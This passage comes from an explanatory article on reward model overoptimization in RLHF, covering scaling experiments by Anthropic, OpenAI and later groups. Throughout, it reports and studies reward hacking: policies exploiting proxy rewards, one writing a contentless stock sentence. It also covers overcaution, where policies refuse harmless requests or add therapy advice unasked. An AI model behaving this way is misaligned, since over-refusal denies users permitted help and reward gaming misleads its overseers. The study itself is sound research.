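- The conversations were different. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. With crowdworkers, the snapshots being compared wrote every assistant turn.
- Preferences may not add up. If snapshot A beats B by two points and B beats C by two points, the reward model's scale implies that A beats C by four, or 98% of the time. People's actual preference for A over C might be weaker.
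- The reward model may simply have been wrong about which replies people prefer.

To separate these, the team calculated Elo scores in four ways. The first used the reward model's scores on held-out prompts, and the second used its scores on the crowdworkers' actual conversations. The third used only the reward model's choice of winner in each comparison, not the size of its scores. The fourth used the crowdworkers' own choices.

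Moving from held-out prompts to real conversations explained a significant part of the shortfall. Replacing scores with choices made little difference, so failures of addition probably mattered little. The rest of the gap was between the reward model's choices and people's choices on the same replies, which is the part the reward model's own errors can explain.

The split-data test could not have detected the effect of the changed conversations, because both reward models scored replies to the same kind of prompt. Even a larger and better reward model might not remove this effect, because a policy that learns only to finish conversations written by other models may do worse when it has to continue from its own earlier replies. Letting the policy write whole conversations during training would address this more directly, and the team planned to do so.

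The crowdworker comparison measured only helpfulness, at a single model size, so Anthropic's evidence that larger reward models are more robust still depends on using other reward models as judges.

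## OpenAI's test with a gold reward model, 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI relied even less on human judges than Anthropic's researchers did, using a large *gold* reward model in place of people from the start. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies trained against those smaller models. This made the true score easy to measure throughout training.

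### One policy, many reward models

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following assistant. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of replies to the same instruction. The instructions covered a broad range of language tasks.
2. The gold model scored both replies, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and set 10,000 aside to check the accuracy of the proxies.
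3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on the other 90,000 comparisons.
4. The researchers optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-n, and tracked the gold score as they went.

The researchers kept the policy, the comparisons and the gold model the same while increasing the proxy's size a thousandfold. A better result therefore can't come from a better starting policy or a different judge, as it could in Anthropic's harmlessness studies. In separate runs, the researchers varied the policy's size and the amount of data. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

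The paper's appendix shows what optimization against a 12-million-parameter proxy can look like, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples (n) | Reply with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
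| 30,000 | A sentence about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the proxy chose the right answer. With more samples, its top choice became a longer, more encyclopedic sentence that was wrong. Scores for a single question vary irregularly like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model can also be wrong, since it scored the pothole sentence above the sponge.

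### Two formulas for the true score

Gao and colleagues looked for simple curves that would fit the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance. For best-of-n they settled on

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for PPO on

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Dividing each formula by d gives the average gain per unit of distance, which makes the coefficients easier to interpret. Under best-of-n, this average starts at α and drops by β for each unit of d. Under PPO, it drops by about 0.69β each time d doubles, so the reward model's guidance worsens more gradually. Roughly, α measures how good that guidance is early on, and β measures how fast it worsens.

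The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, and the researchers say it probably fails near that point. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new curve predicted later scores substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, but the best fits had such small exponents that the result was close to a logarithm anyway.

The team attributes most of β to the reward model's failure on unfamiliar replies, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to ordinary noise. In the comments on the team's forum post, a reader doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues agreed that the distinction is unclear, except for one well-behaved kind of noise.

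The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest of the curve when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The extrapolation was modest, though, because the extra samples raise d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The PPO formula also predicted the later parts of runs from the earlier parts, but the researchers had chosen it after seeing complete runs.

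Neither formula explains why the score falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one kind of proxy that would cause a fall. It matches the true score except at the top of its range, where better replies get lower scores. If this faulty range covers the top 5% of replies, and the proxy still scores them above all others, a single sample lands there 5% of the time. The best of 14 samples comes from there about half the time, and the best of 60 about 95% of the time. Once best-of-n is choosing within that range, more samples make the choice worse.

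According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on its faults. The two formulas therefore describe how OpenAI's reward models failed, and a reward model trained for harmlessness could fail differently.

### What changed as the proxy grew

As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, by roughly the same amount for each doubling in size. Under best-of-n, α changed with size as well. Under PPO, the researchers could use a single α for every proxy, so the whole effect of size went through β. At any given distance, the benefit of the larger reward model is then

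$$\Delta R(d) = (\beta_{small} - \beta_{large})\; d \log d$$

The gain from a larger reward model at the same distance d grows faster than d does. If the larger model lowers β by 0.1, the gold reward score rises by about 0.7 at d = 4.5 and by about 2.3 at d = 10.

At d = 1 the formula gives a larger reward model no advantage, because log 1 is zero. Below d = 1 it favours the smaller one, which is surely an artefact of a curve that fails near the origin. The constant α is therefore only weak evidence that small and large reward models guide a policy equally well at first. The small-change derivation behind the square-root law suggests instead that a more accurate reward model should help from the first update. The best-of-n formula has a finite slope at zero, and the researchers needed a different α for each reward model size to fit it.

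### Where the true score peaks

A peak is a point where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak's location and height are

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For PPO, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, d^*$$

For PPO, α is fixed and β falls, so the peak moves outward, and it also gets higher as long as it lies beyond d = 1. For best-of-n, α changes too, but the peak still moves outward. If α rises or stays the same while β falls, the peak's location, d* = α/(2β), must increase. If α falls, the peak score, α·d*/2, can rise only if d* does, and Gao and colleagues report better gold scores overall for larger proxies.

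Two details in the paper could mislead a reader on this point. The researchers say one might expect larger policies to peak earlier, "analogous to what we see when we scale the RM size". Read literally, this means larger reward models peak earlier, which contradicts the paper's coefficients. They may have meant that smaller reward models peak earlier. The caption to their graph of the highest best-of-n scores gives the formula α/2β, which is the location of the peak, not its height.

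### How much of the gain needs more optimization

The formulas can be used to divide the benefit of a larger reward model into same-distance gain and extra-distance gain. OpenAI published its fitted coefficients only as graphs, so the coefficients below are invented. They illustrate how the division works, not how large each part was in OpenAI's runs.

For example, if α = 1 in the PPO formula, a policy trained against a small reward model with β = 0.4 reaches its peak score of 1.79 at d ≈ 4.5. If a larger reward model has β = 0.3, the peak rises to 3.09, a gain of 1.30, and occurs at d ≈ 10.3. With that reward model, the policy scores 2.46 at d ≈ 4.5, so a developer who switched to it but stopped training at the old distance would gain 0.67, about half of the total. Gaining the other 0.63 requires training to the new peak.

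KL distance is the square of d, so it rises from 20 nats to 106 over that second half. In OpenAI's runs without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Reaching the new peak would therefore take about 2.3 times as many steps as reaching the old one.

The proportions depend heavily on how much better the larger reward model is:

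| β of the larger reward model | Peak d | KL distance at the peak | Best score | Score at the old peak, d ≈ 4.5 | Same-distance share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.8 | 23 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 95% |
| 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 2.46 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 54.6 | 2,981 | 10.92 | 3.14 | 15% |

A slightly better reward model provides almost all of its gain without further training, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak and moving a little further along it changes little. Training further adds much only when β falls a lot. In OpenAI's experiment, β fell by a small amount with each doubling of reward model size, so a developer who doubles the size would expect most of the benefit at the old stopping point. A developer who replaces a tiny reward model with an enormous one might get most of the benefit by training further.

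The last row shows the risk of extrapolating. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so halving β moves it from 20 nats to almost 3,000, which is too far out to trust a curve fitted to ordinary training runs. A run that has to stop well before its theoretical peak would miss much of the gain predicted from the extra distance.

Best-of-n gives a simpler rule. If α stays the same, the larger reward model's curve is higher at the old peak by (β_small − β_large)·d*². Dividing that by the total gain leaves

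$$\text{same-distance share} = \frac{\beta_{large}}{\beta_{small}}$$

If β fell by a quarter, three quarters of the gain would therefore be available at the old distance. The actual split would differ somewhat because α also changed with reward model size in OpenAI's best-of-n runs.

Best-of-n is more efficient per nat of KL divergence, but PPO's gold score eventually peaked higher. At first, PPO's proxy score overstated the gold score by more than best-of-n's did.

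### A KL penalty worked like stopping early

In OpenAI's experiment, penalising KL distance did not give the same benefit as a better reward model. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which ending the run earlier would also have done.

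At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) infers from this that the penalised runs produced a different policy. In the forum discussion, the OpenAI team guessed that the extra training steps needed to reach the same distance under a penalty might be responsible.

Gao and colleagues are less sure of this result than of their others. It rests on gold curves that overlap in a graph, and some other training settings did not produce the same pattern. They also do not know why PPO's built-in limit on each update seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

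Most later experiments also suggest that controlling distance is a crude way to limit overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with a single reward model, which made the policy perform significantly worse. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough when they combined several reward models and lowered the scores of replies on which the models disagreed.

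*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers the explanation that a limit on KL distance keeps the policy near its starting point in every direction, but the reward model can score replies reliably farther from that point in some directions than in others. Its method discourages replies unlike those the reward model trained on, and it avoided overoptimization at KL distances where the ordinary penalty failed. A peak at d = 4.5 therefore depends on the direction in which training takes the policy, as well as on the reward model.

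### Does the result hold up with other models?

Several groups have reproduced the rise and fall of the true score. Fewer have tested the effect of reward model size.

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion, and their proxies 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. OpenAI's labels contained no noise, but Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. The gold score still rose and then fell, and larger proxies again gave better results.

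The comparison across sizes uses the gold score after a fixed amount of optimization, which was n = 12,500 for best-of-n and 3,000 steps for PPO. A small proxy's policy may have been well past its peak by then, which would exaggerate the difference between sizes. The team also ran PPO for 6,000 steps against the largest proxy, because policies moved more slowly when trained against it. The results support the claim that larger reward models help, but they can't show how much of the benefit remains when policies have moved equally far from the initial policy.

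*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same humped curve with Meta's OPT models, using a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and only one proxy size, 1.3 billion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's choices between replies as the true standard. The formula predicted the policy's win rate with half the error of a quadratic curve. According to Canale's summary of the same line of work, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. That result doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size, because in these methods one network serves as both policy and reward model.

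The pattern also appears in newer training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy rewarded for meeting the items on a checklist, or rubric, for medical questions. On a separate set of difficult health questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower 360 steps later, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to OpenAI's size experiment. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, instead of scoring each one. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using each smaller judge in turn. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote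 out their reasoning first.

| Judge training the 4B policy | Best Elo score from the gold judge | Training step of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, verdict only | 1,488 | 420 |
| 8B, verdict only | 1,549 | 460 |
| 14B, verdict only | 1,719 | 430 |
| 8B, with reasoning | 1,507 | 460 |
| 14B, with reasoning | 1,451 | 440 |

Larger verdict-only judges were clearly better, even when the judge was more than three times the size of the policy. But among the judges that reasoned first, the 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but usually trained worse policies. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

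Going from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the best score by 231 Elo points, but the best score came only ten steps later. The larger judge seems to have improved guidance during training more than it extended the useful part of the run. This isn't proof, because Raychev and colleagues do not consider their KL records reliable enough for a comparison at equal KL distances. The main recordings also end at about step 460, so a later peak could have been missed.

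### Why a gold model may flatter large reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. They suggest in their forum post that most of the difficulty may lie in the second gap. In the published version of the paper, they add that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and they expect the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

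This is a serious problem for a claim about size, because the bias changes with the size of the proxy, which is what the experiment varies. The gold model may overrate confident, encyclopedic sentences, as its score for the pothole answer suggests. A proxy with 3 billion parameters, half the size of the gold model, can probably learn that quirk well, and the two models would then share an error, as Anthropic's train and test models could. A 3-million-parameter proxy may be too crude to learn it, and will make cruder mistakes that the gold model's scores reveal. Part of the fall in β could therefore come from larger proxies learning the gold model's errors.

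The story-writing experiment shows that a gold judge can miss repetition across stories. At its best checkpoint, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a verdict-only judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this, but a person reading ten of them would notice.

A gold model much larger than every proxy reduces the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and drove best-of-n up to 8,192 samples. Their main subject is the amount of comparison data, but they also proved a limit that applies to any reward model. If the true scores of different replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL distance K can gain at most

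$$\Delta R \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. With 90,000 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at about 12 nats, and a smaller p would lower it. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains.

A larger reward model might still push the peak past this limit, because the limit assumes that the quality of one reply reveals nothing about any other. Under that assumption, a reward model can't predict the quality of a reply that is absent from its training data. Real reward models can, because they detect similarities between replies, and a larger pretrained network may detect more of them. Aouad and colleagues' result covers only what comparisons can support without pretraining.

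None of these gold-model experiments tested harmlessness training. OpenAI's prompts were general instructions, though the team also saw visually similar curves on WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. A blanket refusal would normally be a bad answer to a general instruction but a good answer to a red-teaming prompt. In harmlessness training, the peak could therefore come much sooner, or overoptimization could take a different form, with the policy staying harmless but becoming useless.

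Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they advise caution in extrapolating the laws. A policy that searches for its reward model's weaknesses might find those that remain in a larger reward model long before ordinary training would have exposed them.

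## What overoptimizing for harmlessness looks like

The gold score in OpenAI's experiment fell when optimization went too far, but a harmlessness score may rise and level off without falling. Replying "I can't answer that" does no harm when someone wants help robbing a bank, and little harm when someone asks about mortgage rates. Overoptimization instead makes the policy less helpful on requests it should have answered.

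### The policies that recommended therapy

Early in Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. These policies advised users who expressed any displeasure at all to seek therapy or professional help. The team concluded that it had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

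As they trained a 52-billion-parameter policy, Bai and colleagues separately scored its replies to held-out red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. They compared those scores with the ones the same reward model gave to replies in the comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the range of the data, but its harmlessness scores reached the upper tail, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. They expected such a policy to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful.

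The reward model in that run also had 52 billion parameters, the most in Anthropic's series, so size did not prevent the problem. Without a matching run against a smaller reward model, it is unclear whether size delayed it. The graph shows only proxy scores, so the evidence that the replies had become less useful is the researchers' own reading of them.

Refusing is easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and can then reuse one stock sentence. The team also blamed its data. Red-teaming workers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the reward model learned mostly from conversations that had already gone wrong. These taught it what a policy should avoid, but rarely included an excellent reply to a harmful request. The researchers had in mind a reply like that of a "hostage negotiator", who explains why the request is harmful and perhaps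 talks the person out of it.

More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much. If a flat refusal is the least harmful reply available, the data contain no better example for the policy to learn from.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The team also planned to have workers pick the best reply instead of the worst. Early trials of a similar rule had confused some workers, who had to provoke harmful behavior while choosing the least harmful reply.

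To address unreliable high scores, Anthropic kept collecting comparisons from its newest policies, but all 22,000 comparisons in that batch concerned helpfulness. An intermediate batch, collected with best-of-n models, had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 from red-teaming. The reward model therefore got many new examples of very good help and almost none of very good refusals.

A reward that mainly punishes mistakes can have the same effect in mathematics. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a policy trained against a process reward model, which scored each step of a solution, mainly to penalise wrong ones. The policy ended up writing the same sentence every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no errors because it contains no mathematics.

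### One policy, with and without a peak

Whether harmlessness training has a peak at all can depend on the judge. The evidence comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper by many of the same researchers. The team trained a new 52-billion-parameter RLHF policy on the older human comparisons, as a baseline for a new method. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots from different stages of training, this time with instructions to choose the less evasive of two replies if both were similarly harmless.

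By that standard, the baseline's harmlessness declined later in training. The researchers also scored 256 replies to each of 64 held-out prompts, using a language model trained to predict how red-teamers would rate a conversation from 0 to 4 for harm. But by this measure, the same policy kept getting less harmful.

The researchers suspect that the policy had become increasingly evasive, which the older data had rewarded but the new instructions penalised. This is a good guess, but the workers also came from a different company than before, and the harm ratings may be poorly calibrated.

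If the guess is right, the decline came from the comparisons, and a larger reward model would not have prevented it. The reward model had learned what the earlier workers chose, and a larger one would presumably have learned it at least as well. A KL distance for "the peak" in harmlessness training would also be meaningless until someone decides how heavily to penalize evasive replies.

In the new method, a language model guided by short written principles chose the less harmful of two replies, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. The resulting policies were almost never evasive, even at the same size as the baseline. The model's harmlessness labels may not be the only reason, because these policies started from a model already fine-tuned on harmless replies that engaged with the request.

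### Over-training in Constitutional AI

Too much training against the new labels also made some policies overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts. It led others to add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to red-teaming. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly said no, then assured the questioner of their own worth and offered to listen. This looks like the therapy problem again, in which a tone that suits a few conversations spreads to nearly all of them.

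Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe several remedies, which they judged by reading replies rather than by measurement. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive replies. They also drew the principle for each comparison at random from a set of 16, which made the reward model's scores more robust.

The third remedy was to make the labels less certain. If a label gives reply A a probability q of being better than reply B, the reward model's loss is lowest when

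$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A label of 99% trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 points between its scores for the two replies, compared with 1.4 points for a label of 80% and 0.4 for 60%. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, it settled on one reply and gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Limiting these to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. Without a limit, policies learned to write more extreme replies.

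Under the formula, smaller gaps mean that an ever more emphatic reply earns less extra reward, which may be why this worked. The limit probably also made harmlessness count for less relative to helpfulness, because it applied only to the harmlessness labels. None of these remedies involved a larger reward model.

### The same imbalance in newer models

Later experiments with Anthropic's data show a similar difference between helpfulness and harmlessness. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, count overly cautious replies as a form of reward hacking. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then optimized four policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a roughly equal mix of both kinds of prompts. Their method, InfoRM, is designed to remove information irrelevant to people's preferences from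 the reward model.

GPT-4 compared InfoRM's policies with policies trained against a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows InfoRM's lead, which is its win percentage minus its loss percentage. A smaller lead means the standard reward model did better against InfoRM.

| Policy | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, with penalty | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, with penalty |
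|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 54.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | −8.1 | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.7 | −2.2 | 20.4 | 51.0 |

The penalty eliminated most or all of InfoRM's lead over every policy on harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, it modestly improved two policies and made the other two worse. If the penalty acted like early stopping, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, the unpenalised policies had gone well past their peak on harmlessness, but some could still improve on helpfulness with more optimization.

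The evidence for this interpretation is indirect, since the table never compares the penalised and unpenalised policies head to head. The win rates also don't show whether the losing replies were too cautious or bad in some other way. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of prompt is large and appears in four language models.

### Over-refusal without a reward model

A policy can refuse too much without having exploited a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several models from 2023 that refused innocent questions because of a single word such as "kill". Critics called this "too much RLHF". According to the book, it is inaccurate to blame the training method, and such refusals have since become less prominent.

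Experiments without a reward model support the book's caution. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on example replies to harmful requests. Some replies contained only a statement of refusal, and others only an explanation of what was wrong with the request. One test used the safe half of XSTest, a set of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

| Safety examples | Safe prompts answered, refusal statement only | Safe prompts answered, explanation only | Safe prompts answered, both |
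|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

With 2,048 refusal statements, the model answered only 16% of the safe prompts. More training increased over-refusal, as overoptimization would, but the policy had no reward to exploit. All these versions complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, so the extra refusals made the model almost no safer on that test.

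The results favour Anthropic's "hostage negotiator" idea, but adding an explanation to a refusal statement helped much less than leaving the statement out. A stock refusal seems easy to over-learn even when a good explanation comes with it.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues that appear in harmful training prompts. A model that sees "kill" mostly in requests it should refuse may learn to refuse prompts that contain the word. The paper proposes extracting such cues and writing harmless training prompts that contain them. In one supervised test with Llama 2, training on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts, while training on the prompts with extracted cues kept refusals much lower. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*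 (2026) notes that existing methods do little to explain why models trained with correct safety labels reject harmless queries.

Rewarding refusals can make over-refusal much worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately flawed scoring rule that gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for not refusing, so a policy that optimizes it perfectly will refuse every ambiguous request. A second rule compares the reply with a reference answer and subtracts 0.2 points for refusing an ambiguous request. *SAVeR²* (2026) takes this approach further, with separate rewards for recognising that a prompt is harmless and for answering it well.

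Even a small policy can limit over-refusal with a suitable reward. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to explore a harmful line of reasoning and then return to a safe answer. It refused fewer acceptable requests than a wide range of other models.

### What reward model size did change

Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the share from red-teaming from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained only on red-teaming comparisons did far worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, and vice versa. In effect, a reward model trained on one kind of data applies the same preferences to the other kind, for instance by scoring refusals above answers even when the request is fine. Size helped in one way that matters for over-refusal, since larger reward models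 learned both sets of preferences more easily from mixed data and their accuracy depended less on the exact mixture.

The researchers also tried giving harmlessness more weight in the loss:

$$L_{total} = L_{helpfulness} + \lambda\, L_{harmlessness}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. These are probably percentage points, since an appendix gives the same figures as increases in the error rate. Setting λ to 2 or 3 gave better average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness than setting it to 1.

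A simplified calculation shows how size could have this effect. Suppose that a refusal always wins the comparison if the request is harmful, and an answer always wins if the request is acceptable. Let p be the probability, as far as the reward model can tell, that a request is harmful. The weighted loss then trains it to predict that the refusal will win with probability

$$P(\text{refusal wins}) = \frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p + (1-p)}$$

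The refusal scores higher once p exceeds 1/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ = 1 and about 9% when λ = 10.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, includes the question "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" Suppose a small reward model recognises the context poorly and puts p at 20%. Raising λ to 10 lifts the predicted chance that a refusal wins from 20% to 71%, so the refusal now scores higher. If a larger reward model puts p at 2%, the same change lifts that chance to only 17%, and an answer still scores higher. On this account, the large reward model lost less accuracy because it was unsure about fewer acceptable requests. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that reward models may first classify a request and then score the response accordingly.

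A larger reward model may help harmlessness training mainly by better separating harmful requests from acceptable ones, and less by letting the policy train for longer. Better separation corrects the reward from the first update, so it improves the policy at a given distance from the initial policy.

A defender of the usual explanation could argue that better separation also delays overoptimization. A policy benefits from refusing everything only if the reward model can't distinguish the video-game question from a request for a bomb recipe. If it can, each needless refusal lowers the reward, so refusals should spread later, and developers can train for longer. The accuracy tests could not have detected this benefit because they used fixed replies and did not optimize a policy.

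That objection is fair, and no experiment here rules it out, but the therapy policies show its limits. The imbalance still developed with the reward model that best separated the two kinds of request, and a different mix of prompts did more to fix it. Better separation also wouldn't improve replies to requests that really are harmful. A reward model could classify every request correctly and still score "I can't answer that" highest if its training comparisons included no better reply.

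A few examples of red-teaming prompts can also improve separation without a larger model. Bai and colleagues tried to detect such prompts by how far a language model's internal activations lay from those for helpfulness prompts. Their measure was the probability that a random red-teaming prompt would look more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt, so 0.5 is chance. Without any red-teaming examples, the best result was about 0.85, from the 52-billion-parameter model. With only ten examples, the 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86 and the largest model reached 0.94. Ten examples therefore let the small model match one about 4,000 times its size that had none, although the larger model still did better when both had them. These detectors were not reward models, and telling red-teaming from ordinary requests is easier than recognising a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

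*RewardBench* (2024) has a harder test of separation, with 250 comparisons in which the reward model should favour an answer to an alarming but harmless prompt and 154 in which it should favour a refusal. A reward model that always favoured refusals would get all 154 right and all 250 wrong. Testing reward models of several sizes, all trained on the same comparisons, would show how much separation improves with size. To find out whether larger reward models can also withstand more optimization, researchers would have to train one policy against each reward model and record how often it refuses harmless prompts as its KL distance grows.

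## Larger policies against the same reward model

Researchers can also train policies of different sizes against the same reward model. A larger policy may score higher at the start of training, but it might also learn to exploit the reward model's errors faster. Larger policies would then offset some of the resistance to overoptimization gained from larger reward models.

### Two policies at OpenAI

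Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, most visibly under best-of-n. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, although the researchers had thought the larger one might overoptimize much faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which they interpreted as the extent of exploitation, was also nearly the same. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

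The larger policy therefore led because it started higher, and optimization narrowed its lead. This differs slightly from Anthropic's runs against a shared 52-billion-parameter reward model, where score curves for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. One possible reason for the narrowing is that a strong policy's replies are more alike in quality, so selecting among them with a reward model brings less improvement. This is a guess, because neither team reports the spread of its policies' scores.

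The 6-billion-parameter policy had also moved less in KL distance after the same number of training steps. If a study stops every policy at the same step, the larger policy will be at an earlier point on its curve, and its slower movement could look like greater robustness.

To explain why policy size mattered so little, Gao and colleagues suggest that RLHF works like Bayesian inference, an idea they take from other researchers. If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ, the best achievable policy is

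$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

The starting policy π₀ is the prior, and the exponential factor acts as evidence. On this view, a larger policy improves only the prior, by modeling the human demonstrations more accurately. The reward model's errors enter through the exponential factor, which is the same for every policy. If the reward model scores a flawed reply one point above a good one and λ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the flawed reply relative to the good one by e², or about 7.4, whether the policy is large or small.

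Under the formula, policies of different sizes can still exploit the reward model to different degrees. If a small policy starts with odds of 1 to 100 for the flawed reply, training raises them to about 7 to 100. A larger policy that starts at 1 to 1,000 ends below 1 to 100. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, while a real policy learns only from replies it happens to write.

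Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes and warn that they may have missed a trend. The two policies differ in size by a factor of five, while their reward models span a factor of a thousand.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to answer medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria and supplied the reward. A panel of three much stronger models then checked the answers again. All three policies reached similar training rewards, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training, and that share grew at a comparable rate at every size.

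*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more favourable result for large policies. In its experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarise Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter reward model because memory was limited. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the policy's win rate from 46.4% to 87.3%. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the same algorithm reached only 28.6% with the same judge. The paper's method for preventing reward hacking raised the small policy's win rate to 78.5% but added less than two points for the large one, which suggests that the large policy had done little hacking without it.

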